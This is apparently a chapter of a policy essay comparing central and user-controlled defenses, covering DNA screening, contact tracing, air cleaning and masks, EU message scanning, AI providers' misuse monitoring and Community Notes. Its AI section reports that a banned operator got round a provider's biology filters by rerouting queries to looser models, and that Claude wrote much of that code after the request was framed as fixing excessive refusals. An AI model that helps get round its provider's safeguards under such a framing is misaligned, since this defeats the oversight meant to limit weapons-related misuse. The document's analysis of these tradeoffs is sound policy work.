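The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory for every business that sells or makes nucleic acids in the EU. Fines could reach 5 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to be adopted in 2027. Until then, Europe has gaps. France, for example, added synthetic DNA to its lists of controlled germs and toxins but, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, has not told suppliers how to screen for it.

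### How well does the screening work?

Two published tests of screening give reasons for concern. In 2023, with FBI approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt placed test orders related to the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 suppliers shipped them. A Microsoft team led by Bruce Wittmann later used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern and ran tens of thousands of the resulting sequences through four screening programs, which missed many of them. After upgrades, the programs caught on average about 97 percent of the designs that seemed most likely to keep working. The team worked only on computers, so its results don't show how many of the missed designs would have been dangerous. Neither test can show how many people don't try because of screening.

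Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on DNA security, aims by 2030 for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppose that 80 percent of companies screened and 90 percent of those caught a given order. A buyer who picked a company at random would be caught 72 percent of the time, but one who knew which companies didn't screen could avoid being caught by ordering from one of them. Sentinel's strategy therefore calls for "strategic ambiguity", enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. This secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the operator's work, as it does with spam filters.

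Screening looks cheap for what it might prevent. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is, so the ratio could be far higher or lower. Mehta and Hopkins warn that the rules could help big companies keep out small ones, because large suppliers can more easily afford to comply. Hovde and colleagues argue that uniform standards would prevent this. Free tools should also help small suppliers. *Closing the implementation gap* describes an international nonprofit's open-source screening software, which a small supplier can run itself.

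Screening DNA orders is unusually narrow for a centralized defense, because most people never order DNA and so no supplier has a file on them. But the operator does learn what a laboratory is ordering, which can reveal its research plans, and the American policy requires suppliers to keep records for at least eight years. A hostile government could use those records to block or spy on particular scientists. Cryptographic screening could hide some of this information from the operator.

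### Following named people

Contact tracing starts with a positive test. Tracers ask the patient where they went and whom they met, then tell those contacts to get tested or stay home. South Korea's investigators also used card payments, phone locations and camera footage during Covid. The health agency sees all of this information and acts on individuals, who may lose two weeks' wages because they sat near an infected stranger.

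A spreadsheet error in England provided unusually good evidence that contact tracing works. In autumn 2020 it delayed the referral of almost 16,000 Covid cases to tracers, and some areas had many more delayed referrals than others. Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber compared the areas afterward and estimated that the error led to more than 125,000 additional infections and 1,500 additional deaths. The areas may have differed in other ways that the comparison missed, but because the delays were accidental, it is closer to a random experiment than most evidence on tracing.

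Contact tracing can work without a central list of who met whom. In the contact-tracing app for England and Wales, phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth. When a user tested positive and agreed to share their codes, other phones checked for a match themselves, so the health service never received a map of anyone's contacts. Chris Wymant and colleagues found that about 28 percent of the population used the app regularly in late 2020. Using a model, they estimated that it prevented 284,000 cases by the end of December. A statistical comparison of areas with higher and lower uptake gave an estimate of 594,000. Both estimates have wide ranges, but even the low end of the first, 108,000, is a large effect for an app that people could delete.

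Central systems did face misuse. Singapore's government had said it would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data, and they had already used it in a murder case. Function creep usually begins with uses like this, which few people oppose. Parliament then passed a law limiting police use to seven categories of serious crime.

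China's health codes are a clear case of capture. A phone app showed a green, yellow or red code, and people with a red one couldn't use public transport or enter most buildings. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province planned to protest because they couldn't withdraw their savings. Officials in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, gave 1,317 of them red codes. They didn't have to modify the system, because a red code stopped a protester just as it stopped an infected person. The authorities later punished five officials, and China dropped most health-code checks that December. One case can't settle *c* or *k* in the earlier inequality, but capture within about two and a half years of the system's launch suggests a high *c*, and *k* was low because the capture was local and people reversed it.

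The table applies the four graded questions to all three systems, taking contact tracing in its central form.

| | Wastewater monitoring | DNA screening | Central contact tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | Strong: everyone the response reaches | Strong: everyone, including people abroad, if it stops an attack | Mixed: many people early on, fewer once cases outnumber tracers |
| Who can refuse it? | Mixed: nobody on the sewer, but a large sample identifies no one | Mixed: buyers can't where it is compulsory, and other people never meet it | Weak: contacts often face a legal duty to stay home |
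| Who can change the rule? | Mixed: the agency chooses what to look for, but others can run their own tests if they can get samples | Mixed: a public body or the supplier sets the list, partly in secret | Weak: the health ministry |
| What if the operator turns hostile? | Strong for a city, weak for one building | Mixed: it can spy on or block laboratories, but not follow the public | Weak: it can find and confine its opponents |

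### Protection that needs no operator

Filters, lamps, masks and home tests need no central database and no one to decide who counts as a threat. They do well on the last three questions as long as they stay voluntary. They are weaker on whether they protect enough people, which depends on how well they work outside a laboratory and how many people use them.

Air cleaning is the best established measure in principle. In a crowded Covid ward in Cambridge, England, Andrew Conway Morris and colleagues found the virus in the air on all five sampling days before they turned on air filters, and on none of the five days with the filters running. The evidence that air cleaning prevents infections is weaker. In an Italian study of more than 10,000 classrooms, students in the 316 rooms with mechanical ventilation had at least 74 percent less risk of catching Covid than students in rooms with only windows,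 but the schools with ventilation may have differed in other ways. A randomized trial in Australian care homes put purifiers in the bedrooms of 135 residents for part of the study. The odds of a respiratory infection were 43 percent lower with the purifiers, but the plausible range ran from a 68 percent reduction to a 4 percent increase. Residents also spend time in dining rooms, where bedroom purifiers don't clean the air.

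A homemade air cleaner made from a box fan and four or five furnace filters costs about $75 and delivers at least 600 cubic feet of clean air a minute. ASHRAE, an engineering society, recommends 40 cubic feet a minute for each person in a classroom when infection is a concern. Two of these cleaners would supply 30 people for about $150, even without any fresh air the room already gets. They are noisy, though, and somebody has to replace the filters.

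Far-ultraviolet light kills germs in the air but barely penetrates human skin, so lamps can run while people are in the room. In a room-sized chamber at the University of Leeds, Ewan Eadie and colleagues cut airborne bacteria by 98 percent with five lamps, the equivalent of changing the air another 184 times an hour. There is less evidence on whether the lamps prevent disease. Older types of germicidal ultraviolet have been tested in the field. In Lima, researchers piped a tuberculosis ward's air to guinea pigs housed above it, and about 10 percent of the animals became infected when ultraviolet lamps were on, compared with 35 percent when they were off. But a recent trial in four Australian care homes found no clear reduction in infections on its main measure, although total infections fell by about 12 percent.

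Jason Abaluck and colleagues tested masks in 600 Bangladeshi villages with more than 340,000 adults. In half the villages, they handed out free masks and had people remind villagers to wear them. Proper use was 42 percent in these villages, compared with 13 percent in the others, and confirmed symptomatic Covid was about 9.5 percent lower. In the villages that got surgical masks, it was 35 percent lower among people over 60. A Danish trial with about 6,000 participants tested whether recommending masks protected the wearer when few other people wore them. Of those given the recommendation, 1.8 percent were infected, compared with 2.1 percent of those without it, a difference that chance could explain. Together the trials suggest that persuading people to wear ordinary masks has a modest effect. They provide less evidence about how well a good, well-fitted mask protects someone who wears it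 consistently.

Home tests cost a few dollars and give the result to the user first. In one American study of 225 infected people, the tests caught 64 percent of the infections that a laboratory test caught on the same day, and 84 percent of those in which the laboratory could grow live virus. The second figure matters more for stopping spread. But in early 2022 only about one in five Americans with Covid-like symptoms reported using a home test.

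Local vaccines remain furthest from use. No field trial has tested the village-made nasal vaccines that Buterin hopes for. An early Oxford trial of a nasal form of the AstraZeneca vaccine produced weak and inconsistent immune responses. Regional factories are a more realistic form of local production. A World Health Organization program based in Cape Town has been teaching manufacturers in poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines since 2021. Africa makes about 1 percent of the vaccines it uses and aims to make 60 percent by 2040. Even if Africa meets that goal, a regional factory's operator could still withhold doses, although several factories are harder to capture than two or three.

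### Getting the number below one

Several partial defenses can together stop an outbreak that none of them could stop alone. Suppose a disease has a reproduction number of 3 and clean air halves its spread, which brings the number to 1.5. Then suppose 60 percent of people wear masks that halve both what they breathe out and what they breathe in. A mask wearer is half as likely to catch the disease and passes on half as much after catching it, so wearers contribute a quarter of the spread they otherwise would. Masks therefore multiply the overall spread by 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, which brings the reproduction number to about 0.83. The outbreak shrinks because this is below 1.

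Masks on 60 percent of faces cut the average amounts breathed out and breathed in to 0.7 of normal each. Multiplying these averages to get 0.49 overstates the benefit, because wearers catch the disease less often, so the people spreading it are disproportionately those without masks. In this example, 40 percent of the population goes without a mask, but about 57 percent of infected people do.

| Share wearing masks | Reproduction number with clean air | Without clean air |
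|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 30% | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 45% | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 60% | 0.83 | 1.65 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 0.98 |

With clean air, the outbreak starts to shrink once about 44 percent of people wear masks. Without clean air, about 89 percent would have to wear them, which no voluntary program is likely to achieve. Mask use in the Bangladeshi villages reached 42 percent, just short of the threshold with clean air. Small differences in uptake have large effects over time. After ten rounds of transmission, 1,000 new cases per round would fall to about 150 at 60 percent uptake but grow to about 4,500 at 30 percent, if nothing else changed.

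Further measures would need to prevent only 14 percent of the remaining spread, and home tests could do that at 30 percent uptake. If one infected person in five learned of the infection early enough to halve their onward transmission, the reproduction number would fall from 1.16 to about 1.05, still above 1. If three in ten did, it would fall to 0.99.

These assumptions are generous. People rarely wear masks at home, and the trials above don't show that ordinary masks halve transmission in both directions. Clean air won't reach every building either. If it halved spread only in places that account for half of all transmission, the reproduction number would be 2.25, and about 74 percent of people would need masks. But unlike masks, clean air protects careless people, as a mail provider's spam filter does, because everyone in the room benefits once the owner has bought the equipment. A building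 code could require it without giving anyone information about who is inside.

People won't wear masks indefinitely, so they also need to know when to start. Wastewater monitoring can provide that warning, which is the best argument for combining monitoring with hardening. If a city publishes its wastewater results, households can decide when to put on masks, and no one needs a list of the infected.

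### What still needs control at the source

Moulange draws on a RAND analysis that found four ways biology favors attackers. Germs spread by themselves while vaccines have to be made and delivered, and one vial costs far less than billions of doses. An attacker can also choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens and keep trying until somebody stops them. Clean air helps most with the variety of pathogens, because a filter doesn't have to be designed for a particular one, and it works before anybody has identified the disease. The forum post *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* says that widespread far-ultraviolet light could in theory stop an outbreak at the first transmission, and so act as a kind of prevention.

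This kind of hardening protects against moderately contagious respiratory viruses, including many that could arise naturally. It protects less well against extremely contagious ones. For Buterin's plague with a reproduction number of 18, clean air might bring the number to 9, and if everyone wore a mask it would still be 2.25. Filters and masks also do little against germs that spread through food, water, insects or sexual contact, or against diseases of crops and livestock. They can't do much for the first victims of a deliberate outdoor release either.

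How much AI changes this is disputed. Kaelber (2026) takes a middle position in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, arguing that AI tools already help moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses but can't invent a new virus from nothing, and that an attacker still needs materials from the biology supply chain. The core of the defense is therefore the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. Kaelber also expects the team needed for such work to keep shrinking. About one protein design in a thousand worked in 2022, compared with half by 2025. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina adds that viruses tend to be either very lethal or very contagious, and that getting around this trade-off is hard, though not impossible. Both arguments make hardening look more adequate in the near term, but they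 offer little reassurance about a well-funded state laboratory.

Experts writing in autumn 2026 mostly wanted layered defenses. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, called for one before AI-enabled weapons become undeniably advanced. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, had set out such a plan in August, covering prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. As the title suggests, they hope attackers will see less point in releasing a pathogen if a country can withstand the attack. This might deter a government, but it might work less well on Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

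The experts differ more over what to fund next. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins called DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the American policy. In the same report, Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy for making misuse harder but said its wording leaves gaps. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, had argued in 2025 that relying on screening and access controls was insufficient because AI can produce proteins unlike anything on a list. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen resilience to biological threats.

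For a few dangers, stopping the work itself seems to be the only good option, and mirror life is the clearest example. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which might evade immune systems in people, animals and plants. Masks would offer little protection if the bacteria could live in soil, and a vaccine for people would not save crops. Some governments are already willing to rule out research in advance. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), an American policy from July 2026 treats some categories of work as too risky to pursue, including dangerous gain-of-function research. Refusing to fund an experiment doesn't require watching the public, but enforcing a ban on secret or private work would require inspectors.

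Control at the source can also expand. Monrad and colleagues write that technical advances have made screening of gene-length orders insufficient on its own. Sentinel is therefore extending its work to contract laboratories, automated laboratories and physical supplies such as live pathogens. AI companies' checks for biological misuse could add more warnings. Sentinel also wants to combine signals of misuse from different parts of the supply chain and pass them to law enforcement. This makes sense because an order that looks innocent to one supplier may look alarming next to the customer's other purchases. But a combined file on each customer gives its holder much more power than a single company's order records do, and most of those customers will be scientists doing ordinary work.

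## Content filtering by platforms and AI providers

A DNA supplier checks only its own customers' orders, but a company that scans private messages for illegal pictures has to scan almost everyone's because it can't know in advance who is sending them. Whether such a filter is worth having depends partly on whether people agree about what it should block and partly on whether software can recognize that content.

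### Who counts as the attacker?

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin distinguishes cyber defense from info defense by how much people agree about the threat. He puts software that warns people about scams in the middle, because people disagree about what counts as a scam more than about whether someone is flooding a website with junk traffic, but less than about controversial events. He says that the more subjective the threat, the more a defense has to draw on a large and knowledgeable group of people, so he calls info defense "inherently more collective". A central filter for disputed claims relies on one operator's judgment instead.

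Known images of child sexual abuse are close to the cyber end of this scale. Most countries ban them, almost nobody defends sharing them, and every copy that circulates harms the child again. Once a trained analyst has confirmed that a picture shows abuse, a filter only has to detect copies of it, which leaves the operator little room for opinion.

A filter for false claims leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever decides which claims are false. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed people had made the coronavirus. It stopped in May, as scientists and officials reconsidered where the virus came from. Facebook had changed its rule, and its software may have worked perfectly in both months, so testing the filter's accuracy would not have revealed the problem with the rule. Buterin would rather give people personal blocking tools, scam warnings in their browsers and collective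 ways to sort truth from falsehood, so that they have less reason to fight over censorship.

However, agreeing that something is wrong isn't enough to justify filtering it. People who want to stop known child abuse images also want to stop new ones, and to stop adults from grooming children (winning a child's trust to abuse them). But new images and grooming are far harder to detect with software than known images.

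### Matching, classifying and scanning the phone

An ordinary digital fingerprint of a file changes completely if one pixel changes. Filters for known images therefore use perceptual hashes, short codes that barely change when somebody resizes or compresses a picture. The best-known system is Microsoft's PhotoDNA, from 2009. Meta has published the code for its own version, PDQ, which works in four steps:

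1. It shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 by 64 gray squares.
2. It picks out the broad patterns of light and dark, discards the fine detail, and keeps 256 numbers.
3. It writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others, which gives a 256-digit code.
4. It compares this code with every code on a list of known images, and by default reports a match if no more than 31 digits differ.

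Two random codes would differ in about 128 places, so accidental matches should be very rare, although the codes of real pictures vary less than random ones. The lists come from bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. American companies must report the abuse images they find to the National Center, which passes the reports to the police.

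The software would match a political cartoon as readily as an abuse image if somebody added the cartoon's code to the list. Outsiders can't easily check whether this has happened, because nobody can publish the pictures behind the codes. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared list of codes for terrorist material, which required no new kind of technology. Governments define terrorist material much less consistently than child abuse.

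A classifier scores pictures or conversations that no analyst has seen. Engineers train it on labeled examples, and the operator chooses the score above which it raises an alarm. A lower cutoff catches more abuse but also flags more innocent people. The classifier also has little information about context. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infected groin for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, which held his email and years of family photos.

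Neither method works on a company's servers if messages have end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read them. On-device scanning, also called client-side scanning, avoids this problem by checking a picture on the phone before encrypting it. In August 2021 Apple announced an unusually careful design for scanning photos being uploaded to iCloud. The phone would compare each photo with a disguised list of images and attach an encrypted result. Apple could read the results only after an account had about 30 matches, and its staff would then check them. The list would include only images supplied by child-safety organizations in at least two countries.

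Within weeks, outsiders extracted the matching software from Apple's phones and made pairs of different pictures to which it assigned the same code. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the European debate, reports that a group of cryptographers and security researchers concluded in 2021 that on-device scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everybody's devices. The operator can learn about a message without breaking its encryption.

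### Ten million false alarms a day

Suppose a service carries ten billion messages a day, of which 10,000 (one in a million) are illegal. A filter that catches 90 percent of the illegal messages correctly flags 9,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the legal messages, it produces about ten million false alarms, and only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

If each alarm took 30 seconds to review, the company would need more than 10,000 reviewers working eight hours a day, mostly reading the private messages of people who had done nothing wrong. If errors are independent, someone who sends 50 messages a day would have a 78 percent chance of at least one false alarm within a month.

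The table keeps everything the same except the rate of false alarms.

| Innocent messages wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 8% |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 50 billion | One every five days | Nearly 100% |

The last row uses the European Commission's 2022 estimated upper limit on PhotoDNA's false matches. This estimate explains how the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* can say that critics made the same prediction about PhotoDNA and "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". That is a good defense of matching, but it doesn't show how a classifier for new images or grooming would perform.

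Police records suggest that a lot of lawful material reaches the police. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 206,000 reports in 2024 and found that nearly half described nothing criminal under German law. Those reports came from several detection methods, and companies apply rules stricter than German law, so the figure doesn't measure any one filter's error rate. CDT's *Letter from Public Interest Technologists* (2023) also predicts that companies will have "enormous incentives" to over-report, with potentially disastrous results for people they wrongly identify as abusers.

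Scanning fewer messages reduces false alarms. According to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*, a July 2025 draft of the European law covered only images and web links. If one message in 20 contains either, a filter that wrongly flags one in 1,000 would raise half a million false alarms a day instead of ten million. Searching where abuse is more common helps much more. If investigators had good reason to search a million messages of which one in 100 was illegal, the same filter would again raise 9,000 correct alarms but only 990 false ones, so 90 percent of its alarms would be correct. But this search would miss every offender nobody yet suspected.

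### Europe's unfinished law

The European Union has been arguing since May 2022 over a proposed law against online child sexual abuse, which critics call Chat Control. The Commission's original proposal included on-device scanning of encrypted messages. The European Parliament rejected that idea, and so did the member states after years of negotiation (Rudl 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). As of June, the two sides still disagreed. The member states wanted to let companies choose to scan all their users, while Parliament wanted to oblige companies to scan suspects (Meister 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*).

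"Voluntary" here means that the company, not the user, decides whether to scan. A temporary law already allows this kind of scanning until 3 April 2028. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), the law covers only messages without end-to-end encryption. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo as the companies that scan.

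The permanent law was still undecided in early December 2026. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, according to the Chinese-language digest's summary of a German diplomatic cable from November. Others would allow only some of these searches. Parliament wants searches limited to known images, aimed at particular users and approved by a judge. Alexandersson (2026) reports in *Chat Control 2* that after the September talks, the member states' chief negotiator had no mandate to accept such targeted orders for private messages.

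Negotiators had provisionally agreed to protect encrypted messages, but a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was leading the talks for the member states, dropped the explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter reports that the German Bar Association warned this could open the way to on-device scanning. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next negotiating session was due on 8 December. If the talks fail, the temporary law stays in force.

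Child-protection bodies argue that matching known images works, is already in use and respects privacy, as the IWF wrote in November 2025. Eurochild, a network of children's organizations, has backed a permanent legal basis for voluntary detection of all forms of abuse, including grooming. The Commission says legal uncertainty discourages some companies from searching across the whole EU. In the November talks, Spain's delegate said a Spanish group had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. TikTok is mostly public, so this is better evidence for policing public posts than for scanning private messages.

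About 500 scientists and researchers signed a letter against the proposal in September 2025. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, quotes parts of the letter in *‘Danger to Democracy’*. In those passages, the signatories argue that on-device detection "inherently undermines" what end-to-end encryption is supposed to guarantee, and that people can evade every known algorithm for finding new abuse images. TechRadar reports that they also feared function creep. Breyer wrote in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 scientists had signed a new letter by 1 December.

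The two sides are partly arguing about different technologies. The IWF's case is strongest for matching, and the researchers' is strongest for classifiers and on-device scanning. But the researchers also say, in a sentence Muffett reproduces in *it is simply not feasible to perform detection*, that software can't find even known images with acceptable accuracy among hundreds of millions of users. If matching is as accurate as the Commission estimated, false alarms would be rare, so that claim has to rest on offenders altering their pictures to avoid detection. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, sensibly proposes that the law treat the two forms of detection separately, and that nobody deploy software for new material without a credible plan to test whether it works.

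### AI companies as a new central filter

An AI company has to process what its users write to answer them, so it has the access that a messaging company lacks when messages are encrypted. In a risk report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists several layers of protection against chemical and biological misuse, including classifiers that check conversations as they happen, later monitoring, limits on access, and investigators who look for organized abuse. The company writes the rules, judges the cases, and blocks requests or closes accounts.

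Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of such a filter in use. It describes misuse that the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development.

| Research | What the filter did |
|---|---|
| Grant application to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the original requests |
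| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models, but not the weakest ones |
| Grant application on how the smallpox family of viruses evades immunity | Allowed it, and Claude drafted the application in about an hour |
| Catalog of venom toxins and software for designing new ones | Mostly allowed it, by design |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research program | Mostly allowed it, by design |

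None of the scientists announced a plan to hurt people, and all their work had possible medical or scientific uses. Anthropic says it does not claim they meant harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that it was "an incredibly nuanced situation". People agree that nobody should build biological weapons, as they agree about abuse images, but there is no list of known files for a filter to match against. A sentence about how a virus evades the immune system can belong to a vaccine project or a weapons project.

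Anthropic had other grounds for suspicion. The chikungunya application named a military research institute, and several users hid their location or worked through resellers. In the last two cases, the company banned the accounts because the users were in countries it doesn't serve, which is much easier to establish than a scientist's intent.

The chikungunya case also shows how quickly people get around such a filter. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American AI models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and notified other companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days and then changed the platform to send biology questions to models with looser rules. Claude wrote much of the code for the change because the operator had described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

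The bird flu case went better. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with weak, older models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help with study design and data analysis. A filter can reduce the danger even when it doesn't stop the work, although the only estimate of the help given in this case comes from Anthropic, whose filter it was.

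Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't separate good from harmful uses of advanced biology, and that the only safe way to offer such abilities is through programs for trusted users. The company would have to verify users' institutions and keep some record of what they ask. The argument is reasonable, but it justifies collecting more information about people because a content filter fails. It would also let a private company decide which scientists can use some of the best research tools. A careful biologist at a little-known university could lose access without having asked anything suspicious.

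### Who checks the filter?

The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic keeps making claims "that cannot be verified". Anthropic has good reasons to withhold the details, which could endanger the scientists or help someone copy the work, but outsiders can't tell whether its suspicions were right without those details. The five cases also come with no figure for how many legitimate researchers the classifiers block, which is needed to repeat the false-alarm calculation. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

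The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and California passed a law with similar aims in 2025. These rules are mostly meant to ensure that companies do enough to prevent disasters, and were not written to give banned users an independent hearing. Anthropic lets banned users appeal, but it decides the appeals itself.

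Anthropic can also see requests from people who never chose to use Claude. It says two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models'. As a result, Anthropic saw login details for a Russian government database and plans for a Chinese police tool that compares people's movements with police records. Anthropic argues that AI companies will keep learning about threats that even governments can't see. That could help with defense, but it is also a kind of intelligence gathering that no legislature has assigned to them.

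### Models that nobody can watch

The filter applies only to requests that pass through the company's servers. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. No provider can then see their questions or cut off their access, and they can retrain the model to remove its refusals. One of the weapons developers in Anthropic's report, a Chinese researcher building software to target air defenses, was already running a self-hosted model alongside Claude.

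Anthropic also accuses rivals of training their models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, and attributes 151 million such exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. It warns that the new model can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible, because a filter that runs on one company's servers isn't part of what another model learns, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in the complaint.

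Monitoring therefore works best against people who need something downloadable models can't yet do. If an open model matches a monitored one six months later, the filter delays a patient, capable attacker by about six months, though it may do more against a careless or impulsive one. Governments could extend the filter's reach by restricting the release of open models, but this would leave everyone more dependent on the companies that remain. Governments could also strengthen later checks, such as DNA screening, which works the same way whichever model produced the design.

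### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes, which adds context to misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter), is the best-known alternative to a central censor for disputed claims. Volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them. In the conference talk *Community Notes*, Baxter (2024) explains that the system shows a note only when people who usually disagree both like it. Buterin calls himself a huge fan of the system.

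The basic formula, which the system's developers published in 2022, predicts how a given person will rate a given note:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the baseline for all ratings, and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's slant is *f*ₙ, so their product is positive when the note suits the rater's side and negative when it doesn't. The note's appeal once slant is accounted for is *i*ₙ. The software counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. It infers viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right. It also penalizes large values, especially of *i*ₙ, so a note needs solid evidence of broad appeal. In the basic version, a note appears publicly if *i*ₙ is at least 0.4.

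Suppose nine raters in ten have a viewpoint of 1 and the tenth has −1, *μ* is 0.2, and no rater is unusually generous. A partisan note gets 1 from everyone in the majority and 0 from everyone in the minority, for an average of 0.9. A second note averages 0.8 on both sides, so it would lose to the partisan note in an ordinary vote. If we ignore the penalty, the formula gives the partisan note a slant of 0.5 and an *i*ₙ of only 0.3, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The second note has no slant and an *i*ₙ of 0.6, so only the second note appears.

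The notes that do appear seem to be accurate. In a 2024 study of 205 notes about Covid vaccines, medical researchers judged 97.5 percent to be entirely accurate. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that after a post receives a note, it gets 46 percent fewer reposts and 44 percent fewer likes than similar posts without one. Over its whole life, however, the post gets only about 12 percent fewer reposts. Together these figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the sharing happens before the note appears. Thomas Renault and colleagues found that notes took about 15 hours to appear on average. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found no clear evidence that introducing Community Notes reduced overall engagement with misleading posts.

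Coverage is the other weakness. A 2025 analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90 percent of submitted notes never reach the public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns for stricter moderation, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes, and found that X did not show a note to all users on 74 percent of them. Some of this follows from the design. If one side firmly believes a false claim, a note correcting it is unlikely to win approval from both sides, so the most divisive falsehoods may be the least likely to get a note.

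X publishes the scoring code and much of the data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation and study who takes part. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that the most active contributor was tied to a security startup that was using an automated process to post notes about cryptocurrency scams. This work may be useful, but it differs from ordinary users correcting one another.

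X still runs Community Notes and decides who can contribute, what the scoring formula is and whether to show notes at all. Its owner, Elon Musk, wrote in February 2025 that governments and traditional media were increasingly gaming the system, and that he was working to fix this. Because X publishes the code, outsiders can more easily notice if it changes the scoring in its own favor, but they can't stop it from doing so.

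### Filters people choose for themselves

Bluesky, another social network, lets anyone run a service that labels posts, for example as rude, sexual or misleading. Users subscribe to the labelers they trust and choose whether to hide the labeled posts, cover them with a warning or see them as usual. Two people can disagree about what is misleading and each get the filter they want. The company still sets a minimum standard for everyone who uses its app. Ad blockers, an older example, run inside the browser and let users pick which lists of unwanted sites to apply.

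These filters depend on companies that can withdraw support. Block Party helped people on Twitter screen out harassment, much as Buterin recommends. In 2023, Twitter changed its terms for outside software that connects to it, and Block Party suspended the service. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, has phased out the Chrome extension format that the popular ad blocker uBlock Origin relied on.

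The four graded questions give these results:

| | Scanning private messages | AI provider's monitoring | Community Notes | Filters users choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | Mixed: abused children, unless offenders switch services | Mixed: everyone, until attackers can use other models | Mixed: readers who see the post after the note appears | Mixed: only the people who use them |
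| Who can refuse it? | Weak: users can only leave the service | Mixed: users can switch providers or download a model | Mixed: readers can ignore a note, authors can't remove it | Strong: anyone |
| Who can change the rule? | Weak: companies and list-keepers, largely in secret | Weak: the company alone | Mixed: volunteers rate notes, X sets the formula | Strong: the user, within the platform's limits |
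| What if the operator turns hostile? | Weak: it can search for any picture | Weak: it can spy on users and cut off scientists | Mixed: it can hide notes, but others can check the scoring | Mixed: the platform can disable the tool |

User-chosen filters give people the most control, but they can replace a central filter only when they protect the person who installs them. That is often the case with disputed claims, scams and harassment, whereas someone who trades abuse images or wants help with a weapon would leave the filter off.

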